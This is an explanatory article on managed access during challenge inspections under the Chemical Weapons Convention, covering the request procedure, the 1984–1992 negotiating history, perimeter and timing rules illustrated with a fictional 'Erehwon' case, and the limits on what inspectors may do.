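# Managed access during challenge inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention

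## What a challenge inspection is and what it could expose

A challenge inspection is a short-notice inspection of any site in a country, military or civilian, requested by another country that suspects a breach of the Chemical Weapons Convention. The inspectors work for the Organisation for the Prohibition of Chemical Weapons (OPCW) in The Hague. Under managed access, the inspected state must let them in but may negotiate what they see in each place to protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. If it holds something back, it must make every reasonable effort to answer the suspicion another way. No member state had requested a challenge inspection by July 2025, according to the OPCW's *Update on the Technical Secretariat's Readiness to Conduct a Challenge Inspection* (2025).

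Governments signed the Convention in Paris in January 1993. It entered into force in 1997 and has 193 member states. Each undertakes never to develop, produce, acquire, stockpile, transfer or use chemical weapons, and to destroy any it has, along with the plants that made them. The US government's *Article-by-Article Analysis of the Convention* explains that every toxic chemical and its precursors count as chemical weapons unless the owner intends them for a permitted use and keeps them in types and quantities that fit that use. Chlorine is therefore lawful at a waterworks but is a chemical weapon in a bomb. The negotiators wanted the definition to cover future poisons as well as known ones.

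All member states sit in the OPCW's Conference of the States Parties. The Conference elects the 41 members of the Executive Council for two-year terms, with a fixed number of seats for each region. The Technical Secretariat, under a Director-General, employs the inspectors. The organisation is small for its task. According to *US arrears leave chemical weapons watchdog facing budget crisis* (Deutsch, 2026), its annual budget is €83 million, and a quarter of that was missing in November 2026, largely because the United States had not paid.

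### Routine inspections and challenge inspections

Each member state declares its relevant plants and stores to the OPCW, whose inspectors visit them regularly to check that the declaration is accurate. The *WIMUNNY26 OPCW Study Guide* (2025), a primer from the World Federation of United Nations Associations, lists these routine inspections alongside challenge inspections and investigations of alleged use, which follow separate rules. In the United States, companies that produce, process or consume certain toxic chemicals must file declarations every year and open their plants to the inspectors, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Challenge Inspection Overview*. The bureau, part of the Commerce Department, escorts OPCW teams at American companies.

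Routine inspections cover sites that the host government has declared. A government that meant to cheat would keep its nerve agent somewhere else, perhaps in an undeclared plant or an ordinary ammunition depot. Members therefore also have the right to request a challenge inspection of any facility or location, declared or not, on another member's territory or in any other place under that member's jurisdiction or control. The US government interprets such places to include ships and aircraft under the member's flag, its military bases abroad and territory that it occupies. Gade (2013), who served for nearly a decade as a chief inspector at the OPCW, considers the challenge inspection the most significant part of the Convention.

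Only a member state can initiate a challenge inspection. The Secretariat has no power to open an investigation by itself, even where an allegation of use is credible, as the Director-General of the OPCW (2025) reminded the Executive Council in October 2025.

A state with doubts about another can also take the milder step of requesting clarification. Under Article IX of the Chemical Weapons Convention, it can ask the other state directly or through the Executive Council, and the other state has ten days to reply. If the reply obtained through the Council is inadequate, the requesting state can demand a further one, and the Council may have the Director-General assemble a group of experts for this purpose. After that, the requesting state can call for a special session of the Council. Member states should try consultation first "whenever possible", but they may go straight to a challenge inspection.

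States do use the milder course of requesting clarification. France, Germany, the Netherlands, Sweden and the United Kingdom filed a joint request through the Council on 5 March 2026, and Russia responded eight days later, according to the OPCW's *Circulation of Note Verbale No. 2026-0164524* (2026). In November 2026 the new Director-General, Sabrina Dallafior, told the Conference that some states had sought clarification over Sudan, according to *禁止化学武器组织提议协助苏丹调查化武相关报道* (2026) from the Russian state agency Sputnik. The *Washington Post* had earlier published allegations that the Sudanese authorities kept a secret stock of chlorine weapons and had tested chlorine bombs. A challenge inspection puts people on the site, while a clarification request produces letters and documents, which a government with something to hide can write as easily as an innocent one.

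### The request and the twelve hours in which the Council can stop it

The requesting state sends its request to the Executive Council and to the Director-General at the same time. Part X of the Verification Annex, the Chemical Weapons Convention's *Challenge Inspections Pursuant to Article IX*, lists what the request must contain:

- the inspected state, and also the host state if the site lies on a third country's soil
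- the point of entry at which the inspectors will arrive
- the size and type of the site
- the concern itself, meaning the provisions at stake, the nature and circumstances of the possible breach, and "all appropriate information" behind the suspicion
- the name of the observer whom the requesting state wants to send

The US government takes "all appropriate information" to mean that a state requesting an inspection may withhold some of the reasons for its suspicion, particularly sensitive intelligence. Suspicion about a hidden site will often rest on a satellite image or an informant, and a government that had to reveal either might prefer not to raise the suspicion.

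The request need not name the location. The requesting state can supply it later, as long as the Director-General can pass it on to the inspected state at least 12 hours before the team lands. The inspected state may not learn where the inspectors are going until days after the request.

The Director-General checks that the request is complete and, if it is not, helps the requesting state to complete it. The Director-General then turns the request into an inspection mandate, which contains the team's operational instructions. The Director-General does not judge at this stage whether the suspicion is well founded.

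The inspected state has no right to refuse a challenge inspection. The US government contrasts this with the Treaty on Conventional Armed Forces in Europe, a Cold War agreement on tanks, aircraft and other heavy weapons, which allowed a state to refuse one. The duty to accept an inspection rests on the state, but a private owner may object. At an American company, the Bureau of Industry and Security would first ask for the owner's consent. If the owner declined, it would help the Department of Justice seek a criminal warrant.

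Only the Executive Council can prevent the inspection. It has 12 hours after receiving the request to do so, and it may act only if it considers the request frivolous, abusive or clearly beyond the scope of the Convention. Three quarters of all its members must vote to stop the inspection, and neither the requesting nor the inspected state may take part in the decision. If the Council does nothing, the inspection goes ahead.

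The US government describes the rule as a compromise. Some developing countries feared abuse and wanted the Council to decide whether each inspection should take place, while the United States and others wanted inspections to follow automatically from a request. The Council can vote to stop an inspection, but this takes three quarters of its 41 members, or 31 votes, which heavily favours the requesting state. The group of Western European and other states, which includes the United States, Canada and Australia, holds ten seats, so the other regions would reach exactly 31 votes if all their members voted to stop. If the inspected state held one of those 31 seats, it could not vote, and the motion would fail unless a Western member supported it. If the negotiators had instead required the Council's approval under its ordinary two-thirds rule, the requesting state would have needed 28 votes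 in favour.

Timing adds to the difficulty. Since the location can follow later, Council members may have to vote knowing which state is accused, of what, and at what type of site, but not where the site is. A suspected state on the Council also has the advantage of early warning, because it learns of the request as soon as the requesting state submits it. Sudan currently has a seat, which it will lose in May 2027, according to allAfrica's *Diplomatic Setback At the Hague Fuels Pressure On Sudan Over Chemical Weapons* (2026). Until then, a request aimed at Sudan would reach its own delegation at once.

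Once the 12 hours have passed, the Council can discuss the case, but this may not delay the inspectors. After the inspection, it reviews their report and addresses any concerns about whether a breach has occurred and whether the requesting state abused its right. If there was abuse, it can consider charging that state some of the cost. The US government reads these powers as allowing the Council to "address" a suspected breach but not to rule that one took place. Here too, certain developing countries had wanted an international verdict, while the United States and others had wanted each government to judge for itself. The inspectors therefore collect facts for some 190 governments, each of which will draw its own conclusion.

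### Who comes, and what they might see

The Director-General picks the inspection team from inspectors the OPCW has designated for challenge inspections, and keeps the team as small as the mandate allows. The team may not include nationals of the requesting state or the inspected state. Representatives of the inspected state receive the team, escort it and negotiate with it throughout.

Unlike the inspectors, the observer represents the requesting state, and is a citizen of that state or of a third one. The observer watches how the inspection proceeds, may make recommendations to the team and may communicate with the requesting state's embassy at any time, but the inspected state decides how much of the site the observer sees. As a rule, the inspected state should accept the person proposed, and the final report must record any refusal. The observer may therefore be an official of the state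 from which the inspected state most wants to keep its secrets, and the Bureau of Industry and Security warns American companies that the Convention's confidentiality rules do not cover the observer.

Before they had finished the treaty, the negotiators knew how much harm this could do. Graham Cooper, technical adviser to the British delegation at the Geneva talks, described the problem in a short article for a specialist bulletin, *Inspections on Request* (Cooper, 1990). The title was the gentler name that negotiators then used for challenge inspections. A request could come "anytime, anywhere", and the inspected state could not refuse it. Cooper's examples of possible sites include chemical plants and ammunition depots, where one might expect to find chemical weapons, but also a plant that assembles nuclear missiles, a communications facility, a mobilisation point and a military command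 complex. Cooper adds that the list is endless, since any civil or military facility could be on it.

A search for nerve agent at such places could expose information that has no bearing on the Convention. To check that a missile carries no chemical payload, inspectors would want to get close to the warhead, whose shape and size may be among a state's most closely guarded facts. In a storage area they would want to open bunkers, and seeing inside all of them would reveal roughly how large the stockpile is. In a command complex they would walk past papers, displays and computers on their way to a storeroom. A chemical company's secrets are less dramatic, but unrestricted analysis of a sample from its pipes could reveal a process that competitors would pay for. Part X forbids inspectors to seek or document information clearly unrelated to the suspected breach, but they would still remember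 what they had seen, and the observer writes reports for a national government.

Inspectors could also piece together sensitive information from small observations. Cooper describes a British rehearsal at a site where staff designed and built components for nuclear weapons. One of the inspectors was a nuclear scientist, and the hosts worried that the team might use many separate glimpses to work out what a particular building was for and how much material passed through it.

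The existence of some facilities is highly classified, but Cooper thought a state could not plausibly deny that a place existed once another state had asked to inspect it. The procedure in the final treaty supports this view, because the requesting state should mark the site on a diagram tied to geographic coordinates, to the nearest second of arc if possible. Denying the site's existence after receiving such a diagram would protect very little and make the government look guilty.

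The negotiators also could not simply have exempted secret military sites, because a government with illegal weapons could then have stored them there. Under Article IX, the inspected state has both the right and the obligation to make every reasonable effort to demonstrate that it complies with the Convention. It must provide access within the site for the sole purpose of establishing the relevant facts, but it may protect sensitive installations and confidential information "not related to this Convention". That condition is difficult to apply because the state may cover an object only if it has nothing to do with chemical weapons, which is what the inspectors have come to find out.

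## How the negotiators arrived at managed access, 1984 to 1992

Diplomats at the Conference on Disarmament, the standing forum for arms control talks in Geneva, spent eight years looking for a rule that would protect a missile from inspectors without protecting a hidden stock of nerve gas. Most of them worked in blocs, though China represented only itself. The blocs were a Western group, a socialist group around the Soviet Union, and the Group of 21, made up of neutral and non-aligned countries such as India, Brazil and Sweden.

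Throughout the 1970s Western governments wanted compulsory on-site inspections, while the socialist countries wanted each state mainly to check its own compliance. *The Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (Bernauer 1990), a guide to the talks, recounts that the United States and the Soviet Union agreed in 1979 that a state could request an inspection in another. The socialist countries took this to mean that the other state could refuse. In 1982 the Soviet Union accepted regular inspections of the destruction of stockpiles, but still rejected compulsory inspections on request.

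### The British and American proposals of 1984

Britain put forward its ideas in February 1984 in a working paper, *Verification and Compliance* (CD/431). Its diplomats wanted every member to be under a "stringent obligation" to accept a challenge. They also expected governments to be reluctant to sign without some right to refuse in exceptional circumstances, so they tried to make refusal rare and damaging to the state that refused.

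A state that refused would have seven days to propose other on-site measures that could establish "beyond reasonable doubt" whether it had broken the treaty. If it proposed nothing acceptable, the accuser could present more detailed information and ask again. After a second refusal the matter would go to a committee of all the members and then to the UN Security Council, and as a last resort states could withdraw from the treaty. In some circumstances a refusal would itself be prima facie evidence of a breach. But the procedure was slow enough to give a state ample time to move a stock of shells. Up to two weeks could pass before an investigation began, and a refusal would add seven more days.

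On 18 April 1984 Vice-President George Bush came to Geneva with a complete and much stricter American draft treaty. By Bernauer's account, a member could request an inspection of any government facility in another member state at 48 hours' notice, and the other state could not refuse. The Americans called this an "open invitation", and the approach became known as "anytime, anywhere". Smithson writes in *Still Rudderless* that it shocked other governments because states had until then monitored arms control agreements from a distance, with satellites and informants. The United States and the Soviet Union had not yet exchanged even a routine inspection.

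The case for such a demand was that no other method would find a hidden plant. A chemical weapons factory looks much like an ordinary chemical works, so a satellite photograph cannot show which it is. Only the superpowers had good satellites, and they might withhold what they learned to protect their sources. A small country that feared its neighbour's chemical weapons would have had to rely on what Washington or Moscow chose to tell it. Bernauer notes that the non-aligned countries shared this view of satellites.

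Even the American draft confined compulsory inspections to government and military facilities, because the Fourth Amendment to the US Constitution forbids unreasonable searches. A separate article let a state refuse inspections of private facilities. A request for a compulsory inspection also needed approval from a panel of five governments, including the United States and the Soviet Union. Delegations from every bloc objected that this panel would decide on political grounds and that its single neutral or non-aligned member would often have the casting vote.

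The Soviet reply was hostile. The pamphlet *To Ban Chemical Weapons*, which Moscow issued the same year, objected mainly that inspectors would learn military and commercial secrets unrelated to chemical weapons, and that the burden would be unequal because the state owned every factory in a socialist country, while most American plants were private. It also accused Washington of trying to wreck the talks so that Congress would pay for new chemical weapons. That charge was propaganda, but the complaint about ownership had merit. In April 1986 the Americans extended their proposal to private plants that supplied the government with goods or services. The Soviet Union insisted on covering all private plants, including those that American companies owned abroad.

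### The British compromise and the Soviet change of course

Britain tried to break the deadlock on 15 July 1986 with a second paper, CD/715. The Foreign Office minister Timothy Renton described the proposal to Parliament (Hansard, 1986). Under it, any state could request a challenge inspection, and the accused state would then have ten days to demonstrate that it was complying. It would normally do so by admitting an international team. In exceptional circumstances it could refuse direct inspection, provided it demonstrated compliance by other means.

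The British paper of 1984 required a state that refused an inspection to offer alternatives. In 1986, offering alternatives became a legitimate way for a state to meet its inspection obligation. Britain did not describe the alternatives in detail, but delegates later discussed watching a building from outside, photographing it, taking samples around it and installing an automatic sampler inside.

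The United States did not support alternative measures. According to Bernauer, it proposed "managed access" instead. Under alternative measures, the owner of a missile plant might keep inspectors at the fence and give them air samples, while managed access would let them inside. Greco's *The Protection of Confidential Information Under the Projected Chemical Weapons Convention* (1991) draws the same distinction and adds that alternative measures raise the awkward question of who decides whether the alternative is good enough.

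The Soviet position changed in steps during 1987. In February the Soviet Union accepted compulsory challenge inspections at declared facilities and at sites where chemical weapons had reportedly been used. In March it admitted for the first time that it possessed such weapons. In August its foreign minister, Eduard Shevardnadze, accepted challenge inspections at short notice without a right of refusal. Later that year the Soviet Union accepted the American version, with some reservations, going further than Britain had asked. In October it invited the delegations to its chemical weapons base at Shikhany, where about 130 representatives of 51 states inspected samples of its arsenal.

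Mikhail Gorbachev was by then in power in Moscow, and Bernauer attributes the change mainly to internal developments in the socialist countries. He also says that the British proposal had paved the way. Bernauer was writing in 1989 from conference documents and press reports, so his explanation does not rest on Soviet archives. It is consistent with other Soviet decisions, since Moscow had accepted inspections under the Stockholm agreement on military manoeuvres in 1986 and again under the treaty on intermediate-range missiles in December 1987. In January 1989 the British minister William Waldegrave told Parliament, according to Hansard, that the concept under discussion in Geneva was "largely drawn from" his government's proposal.

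### The fear of abuse and the last word

After the superpowers agreed on the principle, it became clear that China and several leading non-aligned countries, including Argentina, Brazil, India and Yugoslavia, also had objections. They worried that a government might request an inspection to embarrass a rival or gather intelligence. Bernauer found that they had not explained their reasons in detail and suggests that they may have been thinking of their industries, their armed forces or a hostile neighbour.

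Their strongest argument was against leaving the verdict to the requesting state, which Western governments and by then the socialist ones preferred. India objected that the accuser and the accused might agree, for political reasons, that nothing was wrong when something was, leaving every other member with an undisclosed breach. India wanted the Executive Council to decide, since a violation threatens all members, not only the one that complained.

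Delegates suggested several ways to discourage abuse. The Soviet Union proposed in 1987 that victims receive compensation. Another proposal would have made the requesting state pay for the inspection if the team found no breach, much as under the Treaty of Tlatelolco of 1967, which bans nuclear weapons from Latin America. A third would have limited how many inspections a state could request and how many it had to accept. The proposals for compensation and penalties were weak because nobody had defined abuse. Many observers put more trust in the threat of retaliation, since a state that requested an inspection on a pretext could expect to be inspected in return.

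The delegates also had to settle what would happen if the inspected state offered something less than full access and the other side did not accept it. Bernauer calls this the "last word" problem and records three answers:

- The inspectors get full access unless the requesting state agrees to less. Most Western and socialist countries preferred this.
- The inspectors decide. China and India gave this some support.
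- The Executive Council decides, as Pakistan and some other non-aligned countries wanted.

Each option had a drawback. If the inspectors decided, governments would pressure them and compete to get sympathetic inspectors onto the list. If the Council decided, it might delay or vote on political grounds while the accused state cleared the site. Full access avoided both problems but did not protect a government with a real secret.

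In 1990 Carl-Magnus Hyltenius of Sweden, who chaired the committee drafting the treaty, tried to make the procedure less accusatory. On 6 August he recorded an agreement to call it "inspection on request". Johan Molander, deputy head of the Swedish delegation, described the effort in the same issue of the bulletin as Cooper's article. "Concern about compliance" replaced "suspicion", and states could try consultation and clarification before they asked for an inspection. More important, the international organisation would manage the inspection, not the accusing state. The non-aligned delegates who took part accepted compulsory inspections on that condition, more clearly than Molander had expected. The finished treaty nevertheless uses the term "challenge inspection".

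China wanted instead to limit inspections to sites "relevant" to the Convention and to have the organisation examine each request before inspectors travelled. Molander thought this would defeat the purpose. The accused state could use the delay to clear the site, and the Council, which had no information of its own, could not tell whether a place was relevant, so its members would vote according to which states they liked or feared. No other country supported the substance of the Chinese proposal.

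### Washington's second thoughts

In September 1989 the American representative in Geneva called the US and Soviet positions on challenge inspections "identical". A year later his delegation had no firm position because Washington was reviewing its policy. Other Western delegates began to suspect that the review was moving towards a right to refuse inspections. Molander wrote that the United States was now "not taking yes for an answer" on an idea it had proposed in 1984.

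Britain had meanwhile grown more confident. After a series of trial inspections, some at nuclear weapons sites, a British minister told the conference in 1990 that Britain could grant access to any site in the United Kingdom. Many delegates took this as a message to Washington. The American offer had probably seemed to carry little risk while Moscow was certain to reject it. Once Moscow had accepted, American officials had to consider the prospect of foreign inspectors at their own most secret sites.

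In May 1991 the first President Bush removed two other obstacles by giving up the right to retaliate with chemical weapons and a plan to keep two percent of the American stockpile until other states had joined. He also called for a target date for finishing the negotiations, which the White House then set at May 1992. Delegates thought they were close to agreement. On 15 July, however, the United States submitted a new paper on challenge inspections, CD/CW/WP.352, with Australia, Japan and the United Kingdom as co-sponsors.

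The accused state and the inspectors would negotiate the site's perimeter, but the accused state would have the final say, according to CBW Events' *July 2021 selections* (2021), part of a chronology of chemical and biological warfare. Peter Herby, who worked on disarmament for the Quakers, adds in a conference volume edited by Zanders (1995), *The 2nd Gulf War and the CBW Threat*, that the inspection could start up to a week late and that disputes over access would go to the Executive Council. Under managed access a state might cover a machine or close a room, but the final say on the perimeter could have let it exclude an entire hangar from the inspection.

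Unnamed officials at the US Defense Department told reporters that they were worried about stealth aircraft, which are hard to detect by radar. *Newsweek* explained that the makers used graphite cloth and special hardening chemicals, so a vapour sample might reveal how the aircraft were made. This was the best argument of those who feared spying, because inspectors looking for nerve agents need to sample the air, and a sheet that hides an aircraft's shape doesn't contain its fumes. Herby also writes that the new paper apparently resulted from the concerns of American intelligence agencies. The Chemical Manufacturers Association, whose members accounted for about 90% of American production, was also worried about secrecy. It had endorsed the treaty in 1987 but pressed for protection of its members' trade secrets.

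Critics replied that a cheat would use the same rule. Martin Lancaster, a congressman who observed the talks, guessed that the proposal would reduce the chance of verifying the treaty to "no better than 10 or 15 percent". Herby reports a more specific objection, that suspect sites would face less intrusive inspections than ordinary chemical plants whose owners had declared them. Industry might then ask why it should accept the stricter regime. Even with unprecedented access after the Gulf War, UN inspectors in Iraq were still struggling to establish the size of the chemical stockpile. Commentators also noted that the United States had not yet tried managed access at any of its secret sites. It was asking for an exemption because of a fear it had not tested, while British officials had tried the method on nuclear weapons.

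The British government still co-sponsored the paper, but with little enthusiasm. The minister Douglas Hogg called it "the US proposals" (Hansard, 1991). When a member of Parliament asked whether Britain still supported inspections "anytime, anywhere, without right of refusal", Hogg answered only that intrusive challenge inspections would be essential.

Pakistan praised the paper as "a brave and positive attempt to break the deadlock", and China reportedly welcomed it in private. Sympathetic negotiators saw it as a step towards a system that developing countries could accept. The United States feared spying and the non-aligned countries feared abuse, so they made much the same demand. In August, France proposed amendments to make the inspections compulsory and more intrusive again, reportedly with the support of the other Western countries and the Soviet Union, which was now, seven years after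 its pamphlet, defending intrusive inspections against the United States.

### What the 1992 text changed

In its 1992 session, the Conference on Disarmament left challenge inspections to the committee's chairman. He held open consultations on them and on the size, composition and voting rules of the Executive Council. The two subjects were linked because governments were unlikely to give the Council power over inspections before they knew who would sit on it and what majority it would need.

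The treaty kept much of what the four-state paper had offered the inspected state on the perimeter. The inspected state may propose its own line, and that line prevails if negotiations fail. But the line must now enclose the whole area that the requesting state has drawn, so a government can no longer leave the suspect hangar outside. The treaty also sets deadlines in hours for each stage. The Council no longer has the task of settling disputes over access during an inspection. Those who had wanted a political filter on requests got only a 12-hour period in which the Council can stop one. The Soviet idea of compensation survives only in the provision that the requesting state may be charged for an abusive request.

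The treaty covers private sites as well as public ones, though a state may take its constitutional rules on searches into account when it grants access. For access inside the perimeter, the negotiators combined managed access with the British idea of 1986 that a state refusing access to part of a site must try to address the suspicion by other means. The inspectors report how much access and cooperation the state gave them.

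## Agreeing on the perimeter and the time of entry

Before the inspectors enter a site, they and the inspected state negotiate its boundary. Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention sets a deadline for each stage, counted from the team's arrival at the point of entry, usually an airport. At an undeclared site, the inspected state may keep the team outside for up to 108 hours after that arrival. It learns the location at least 12 hours before the team lands, so it can have five days between learning which site is under suspicion and letting the inspectors in.

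### Where the line runs

The requesting state draws the requested perimeter. The line must:

- run at least 10 meters outside any building or other structure
- not cut through an existing security fence or other enclosure
- run at least 10 meters outside any security enclosure that the requesting state wants to include

If the requesting state breaks one of these rules, perhaps because it had poor information, the inspectors redraw the perimeter. The US government explains that the 10-meter gap stops a requesting state from forcing access to a building by drawing the perimeter along its outer wall. Access to each building must still be negotiated. The perimeter may also run entirely inside a fence, so a requesting state can single out one part of a large base.

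If the inspected state accepts this line, it becomes the final perimeter. If not, the inspected state has until hour 24 to offer an alternative perimeter, which must contain the whole of the requested one. Under looser rules, the alternative "should" also stay close to the requested line, normally follow any existing security barrier, and meet at least two of three tests: it does not enclose a significantly greater area, it runs a short and uniform distance from the requested line, and part of the requested line is visible from it.

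The US government reads the word "should" as letting the inspected state draw the alternative perimeter wherever it likes, as long as it encloses the requested area. It values this freedom for constitutional reasons, since American officials could move the perimeter outward to have the inspectors patrol a public road and keep them off private land.

The inspected state must give access within both perimeters, so a wider line does not shrink the area open to inspection. But the inspectors must wait outside the line, so a wider one keeps them farther from the buildings. *The Conduct of Challenge Inspections Under the Chemical Weapons Convention* (Tucker, 2002) reports on a workshop in Washington where 28 experts from eight countries discussed such tactics. The experts thought a state might want a wider perimeter to keep the inspectors away from sensitive buildings while they watched the gates,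 or to dilute the search, since a larger site has more places to hide things taken from the suspect building. Around a square site one kilometer across, moving each side out by 250 meters more than doubles the area.

The two sides can negotiate for up to 72 hours after the team reaches the site. If they still disagree, the alternative perimeter becomes final, so the inspected state gets the perimeter it proposed if it holds out.

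### The timetable

The deadlines depend on whether the inspected state has declared the site. In this table, hour 0 is the team's arrival at the point of entry, and each figure is the latest time the rules allow.

| Stage | Undeclared site | Most declared sites |
|---|---|---|
| Inspected state learns the location | 12 hours before arrival | 12 hours before arrival |
| Inspected state begins recording vehicles that leave | Hour 12 | Hour 12 |
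| Inspected state offers an alternative perimeter | Hour 24 | Declared boundary normally applies |
| Team reaches the site | Hour 36 | Hour 24 |
| Team enters | Hour 108 | Hour 27 |
| Inspection ends, unless the inspected state agrees to extend it | 84 hours after entry | 84 hours after entry |

The figure of 108 hours is the sum of 36 hours to reach the site and 72 hours to bargain there.

The workshop applied these rules to a fictional case by Thomas Cataldo of the US Defense Department. The United States suspects an invented country, Erehwon, of making nerve agent at a chemical complex of about 700 acres and 50 buildings. Erehwon has declared none of the plants there. The American request reaches The Hague at 7:45 a.m. on Monday 1 July, and the Executive Council does not stop it. At 4 a.m. on Tuesday the Director-General tells Erehwon which site the inspectors want to see.

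Four inspectors land at 5 p.m. on Tuesday, which is hour 0. They are an advance party, because the airlines cannot seat all 30 on one flight.

At hour 16, Erehwon offers a larger perimeter than the requested one, which ran close to the fence. The new line follows the outer edge of a railway bed, the far bank of a river and the south side of a highway. An hour later, the Technical Secretariat tells the advance party to accept it if the line moves to the near bank of the river.

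Erehwon agrees to the change at hour 28. In the intervening hours, it has insisted that nobody leave for the site until the other 26 inspectors have landed and its officials have examined the equipment. Under a strict reading of Part X, talks at the point of entry should have ended at hour 24.

At hour 33, the team arrives near the site after a 150-mile drive. It is 2 a.m. on Thursday, three hours before the deadline. Officials then brief the inspectors on the site's layout, the work done there and safety.

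**Hour 108.** The inspectors enter at 5 a.m. on Sunday.

The two sides had settled the perimeter 80 hours earlier, so the time meant for negotiating it was spent waiting. Part X requires the inspected state to grant access "as soon as possible", and within 108 hours at most. Tucker notes that the US Defense Department nevertheless considers the full 108 hours an absolute right, and that others dispute this.

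The inspected state may legitimately need some of this time to find out who owns the site, obtain a usable map and protect secrets unrelated to chemical weapons. In the United States, according to the Bureau of Industry and Security, a site's owner has four hours to answer the government's request for consent. If a site has several owners and all of them refuse, officials need a separate warrant for each.

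Once the inspectors enter, they have 84 hours, counted day and night. Tucker's experts expected each inspector to divide every 24 hours into eight of inspection, eight of reports and other support work, and eight of rest. An uncooperative host can waste some of this time. On the Monday, for example, Erehwon's inspectors find that the staff have been ordered to stay at home, and they wait outside several buildings while someone looks for the keys.

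Delays before the team lands do not count against the inspected state's 108 hours. The OPCW reported that 51 of the 193 member states had not designated a point of entry by 31 May 2025. Another 29 issued inspectors visas lasting a year or less, although the Convention requires at least two years, and 20 had given no usable information on visas. A last-minute visa application could warn a government that inspectors are coming before it knows where they want to go. The workshop's participants expected even a state without a seat on the Council to hear of the request early. In the fictional case, 141 hours pass between the request and the team's entry.

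### Faster entry at declared sites

At most declared sites, the inspected state must bring the team to the boundary by hour 24. The briefing and discussion of the inspection plan can then take at most three hours, so the inspectors enter by hour 27, which is 39 hours after notice. The US government explains that the negotiators wanted a challenge inspection to happen at least as quickly as a routine inspection of the same site. Routine inspections of these sites allow between 39 and 123 hours, depending on the type of facility. Sites that a state has declared as former chemical weapons development centers receive no routine inspections. At these sites, the state and the inspectors have 12 hours at the boundary to negotiate access, and the inspectors enter by hour 36.

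At an industrial complex, the faster rules apply only to the declared plant, not to the rest of the site. They also exclude some declared plants, which the Convention calls "other chemical production facilities" and which make organic chemicals outside its lists of chemicals of concern. If the requesting state draws a perimeter significantly larger than the declared one, the slower rules apply again. A state hiding a workshop next to a declared plant could therefore gain the full 108 hours. The inspected state has a better claim to time at an undeclared site, where it may never have planned for an inspection, but a state that was cheating would also choose such a site.

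### What the inspectors may do while they wait

The inspectors can start work as soon as they reach the alternative or final perimeter, whichever comes first. They may use satellite positioning or local landmarks to check that their hosts have brought them to the right place. They may then watch the exits and take samples in a band up to 50 meters wide just outside the perimeter.

By hour 12, the inspected state must begin recording the vehicles that leave the requested perimeter by road, air or water. It can keep traffic logs, take photographs or film the exits, and it gives the results to the team on arrival. The US government says the purpose is to record, and possibly discourage, attempts to remove evidence. The inspected state need not stop or search the vehicles. Tucker reports that the OPCW considers this self-monitoring "utterly lacking in credibility". To make its records more credible,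 the state can let some inspectors go ahead to the exits, or it can use chemical detection equipment that the team supplies.

After the inspectors take over, they identify the exits and log and film the traffic. They may go under escort to any other part of the perimeter to check for more exits, and they may inspect departing vehicles under managed access. American negotiators insisted that Part X refer to "vehicular traffic", so that the team would have no right to inspect every vehicle.

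Inspectors may not search people entering or leaving the site, vehicles entering it, or personal passenger cars leaving it. The US government interprets the exemption for personal cars to include small trucks and recreational vehicles that belong to individuals, but not government, military or commercial vehicles. During one trial inspection at a commercial chemical plant, dozens of vehicles left at a shift change. The inspectors could not check them all, so they concentrated on tankers and large trucks carrying drums.

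Within the 50-meter band, the inspectors may sample air, soil and effluent, and take wipes, which pick up residue from surfaces, without the inspected state's agreement. They need its agreement to take samples inside the perimeter or to enter a building in the band. They must point any directional instrument towards the site. At a declared site, the inspected state may choose to place the band inside the boundary.

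The position of the perimeter affects how much the inspectors can learn from their samples. Erehwon's perimeter put parts of the band on a highway and a railway track. Soil there could contain residues from passing traffic, and would probably be less useful than soil taken beside the factory fence.

### Whether a cheat could use the delay

A government that is hiding weapons can start clearing the site as soon as it hears of the request, and five days' notice seems to give it ample time. Defenders of the timetable can answer that a large stock of agent is hard to move unseen and leaves residues behind.

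International inspectors are at the exits for the last 72 of the 120 hours. The risk is greatest in the 48 hours before they get there. The inspected state need not record any traffic for the first 24 of those hours, and it keeps the records itself for the next 24, when it could send out a convoy of trucks and leave them out of the log. A requesting state with good satellites might still see the convoy.

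Small items are a problem throughout. The workshop's participants saw nothing, at least in theory, to stop staff from taking incriminating documents and other evidence away in their own cars. A few hundred grams of agent from a laboratory would also fit in a car, and staff can delete computer files without leaving the site. The inspectors would have a better chance of detecting the removal of tons of agent, filled shells or production equipment, because moving these takes trucks, and any trucks that have not left by hour 36 must pass the inspectors.

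The second part of the defense depends on whether traces of chemical weapons last long enough for inspectors to find them. The negotiators clearly expected chemical weapons to leave traces, because Part X refers to degradation products, the substances that remain when an agent breaks down. But Part X gives no figure for how long traces last, and Tucker's workshop was a discussion, so it could not test this. That would depend on the agent, the surface and how thoroughly the staff had cleaned it. Washing down a factory also produces waste water, which the inspectors may sample if it reaches the 50-meter band.

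Even where traces survive, inspectors have to sample the right places. The Technical Secretariat estimated that a team could in practice collect and analyze only five to seven samples on site during a challenge inspection: two of soil or wipes, two or three of liquids and one or two of waste water. At a complex of 50 buildings, the team would need good intelligence to decide where to take them. Tucker thought inspectors were unlikely to find filled munitions and more likely to find a pattern of anomalies, such as records that do not match the plant's stated purpose.

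The delay is therefore most useful to a state with a small research program, and less so to one with a large stockpile or factory. A state with a stockpile would have to move it within two days and might leave traces behind. Shortening the 72 hours of bargaining would do little about this, since the inspectors are already at the gates by then. Getting them there sooner would help more. In the fictional case, the Director-General orders the team leader to negotiate for some inspectors to go to the requested perimeter as soon as possible after landing. Erehwon refuses, as Part X allows.

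## What the inspected state may cover, switch off or restrict

Before the inspectors go in, people who work at the site brief them on its layout. Under Part X of the Chemical Weapons Convention, they must provide a scale map or sketch showing every structure, and explain which staff and records are available. The inspected state may also name the equipment, documents and areas that it considers sensitive and unrelated to the inspection. Doing so reveals where the secrets are, but a host that names nothing at the briefing and refuses access to a room the next day will look as if it is making up excuses.

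The team then writes an inspection plan setting out which areas the inspectors want to enter, what they want to do there and whether they will split into subgroups. The inspected state sees the plan and can propose changes, then or at any later stage, to protect sensitive things unrelated to chemical weapons. The inspectors only have to "take into consideration" these proposals.

This seems to favour the inspectors, but the plan does not settle what they may actually do. Paragraph 47 of Part X leaves four matters to negotiation:

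- how much access the inspectors get to each place
- what they may do there, including taking samples
- what the inspected state's own people will do for them, such as operating a piece of equipment
- what information the inspected state will provide

The US government concludes that in a challenge inspection, inspectors need the inspected state's agreement for everything they do inside the perimeter. In a routine inspection, they have a general right to interview staff, read documents and obtain photographs and samples. On the US reading, they must negotiate for each of these in a challenge inspection. When inspectors investigate an alleged chemical attack, they may collect whatever samples they consider necessary, because the negotiators thought that states would have fewer unrelated secrets to protect in such cases.

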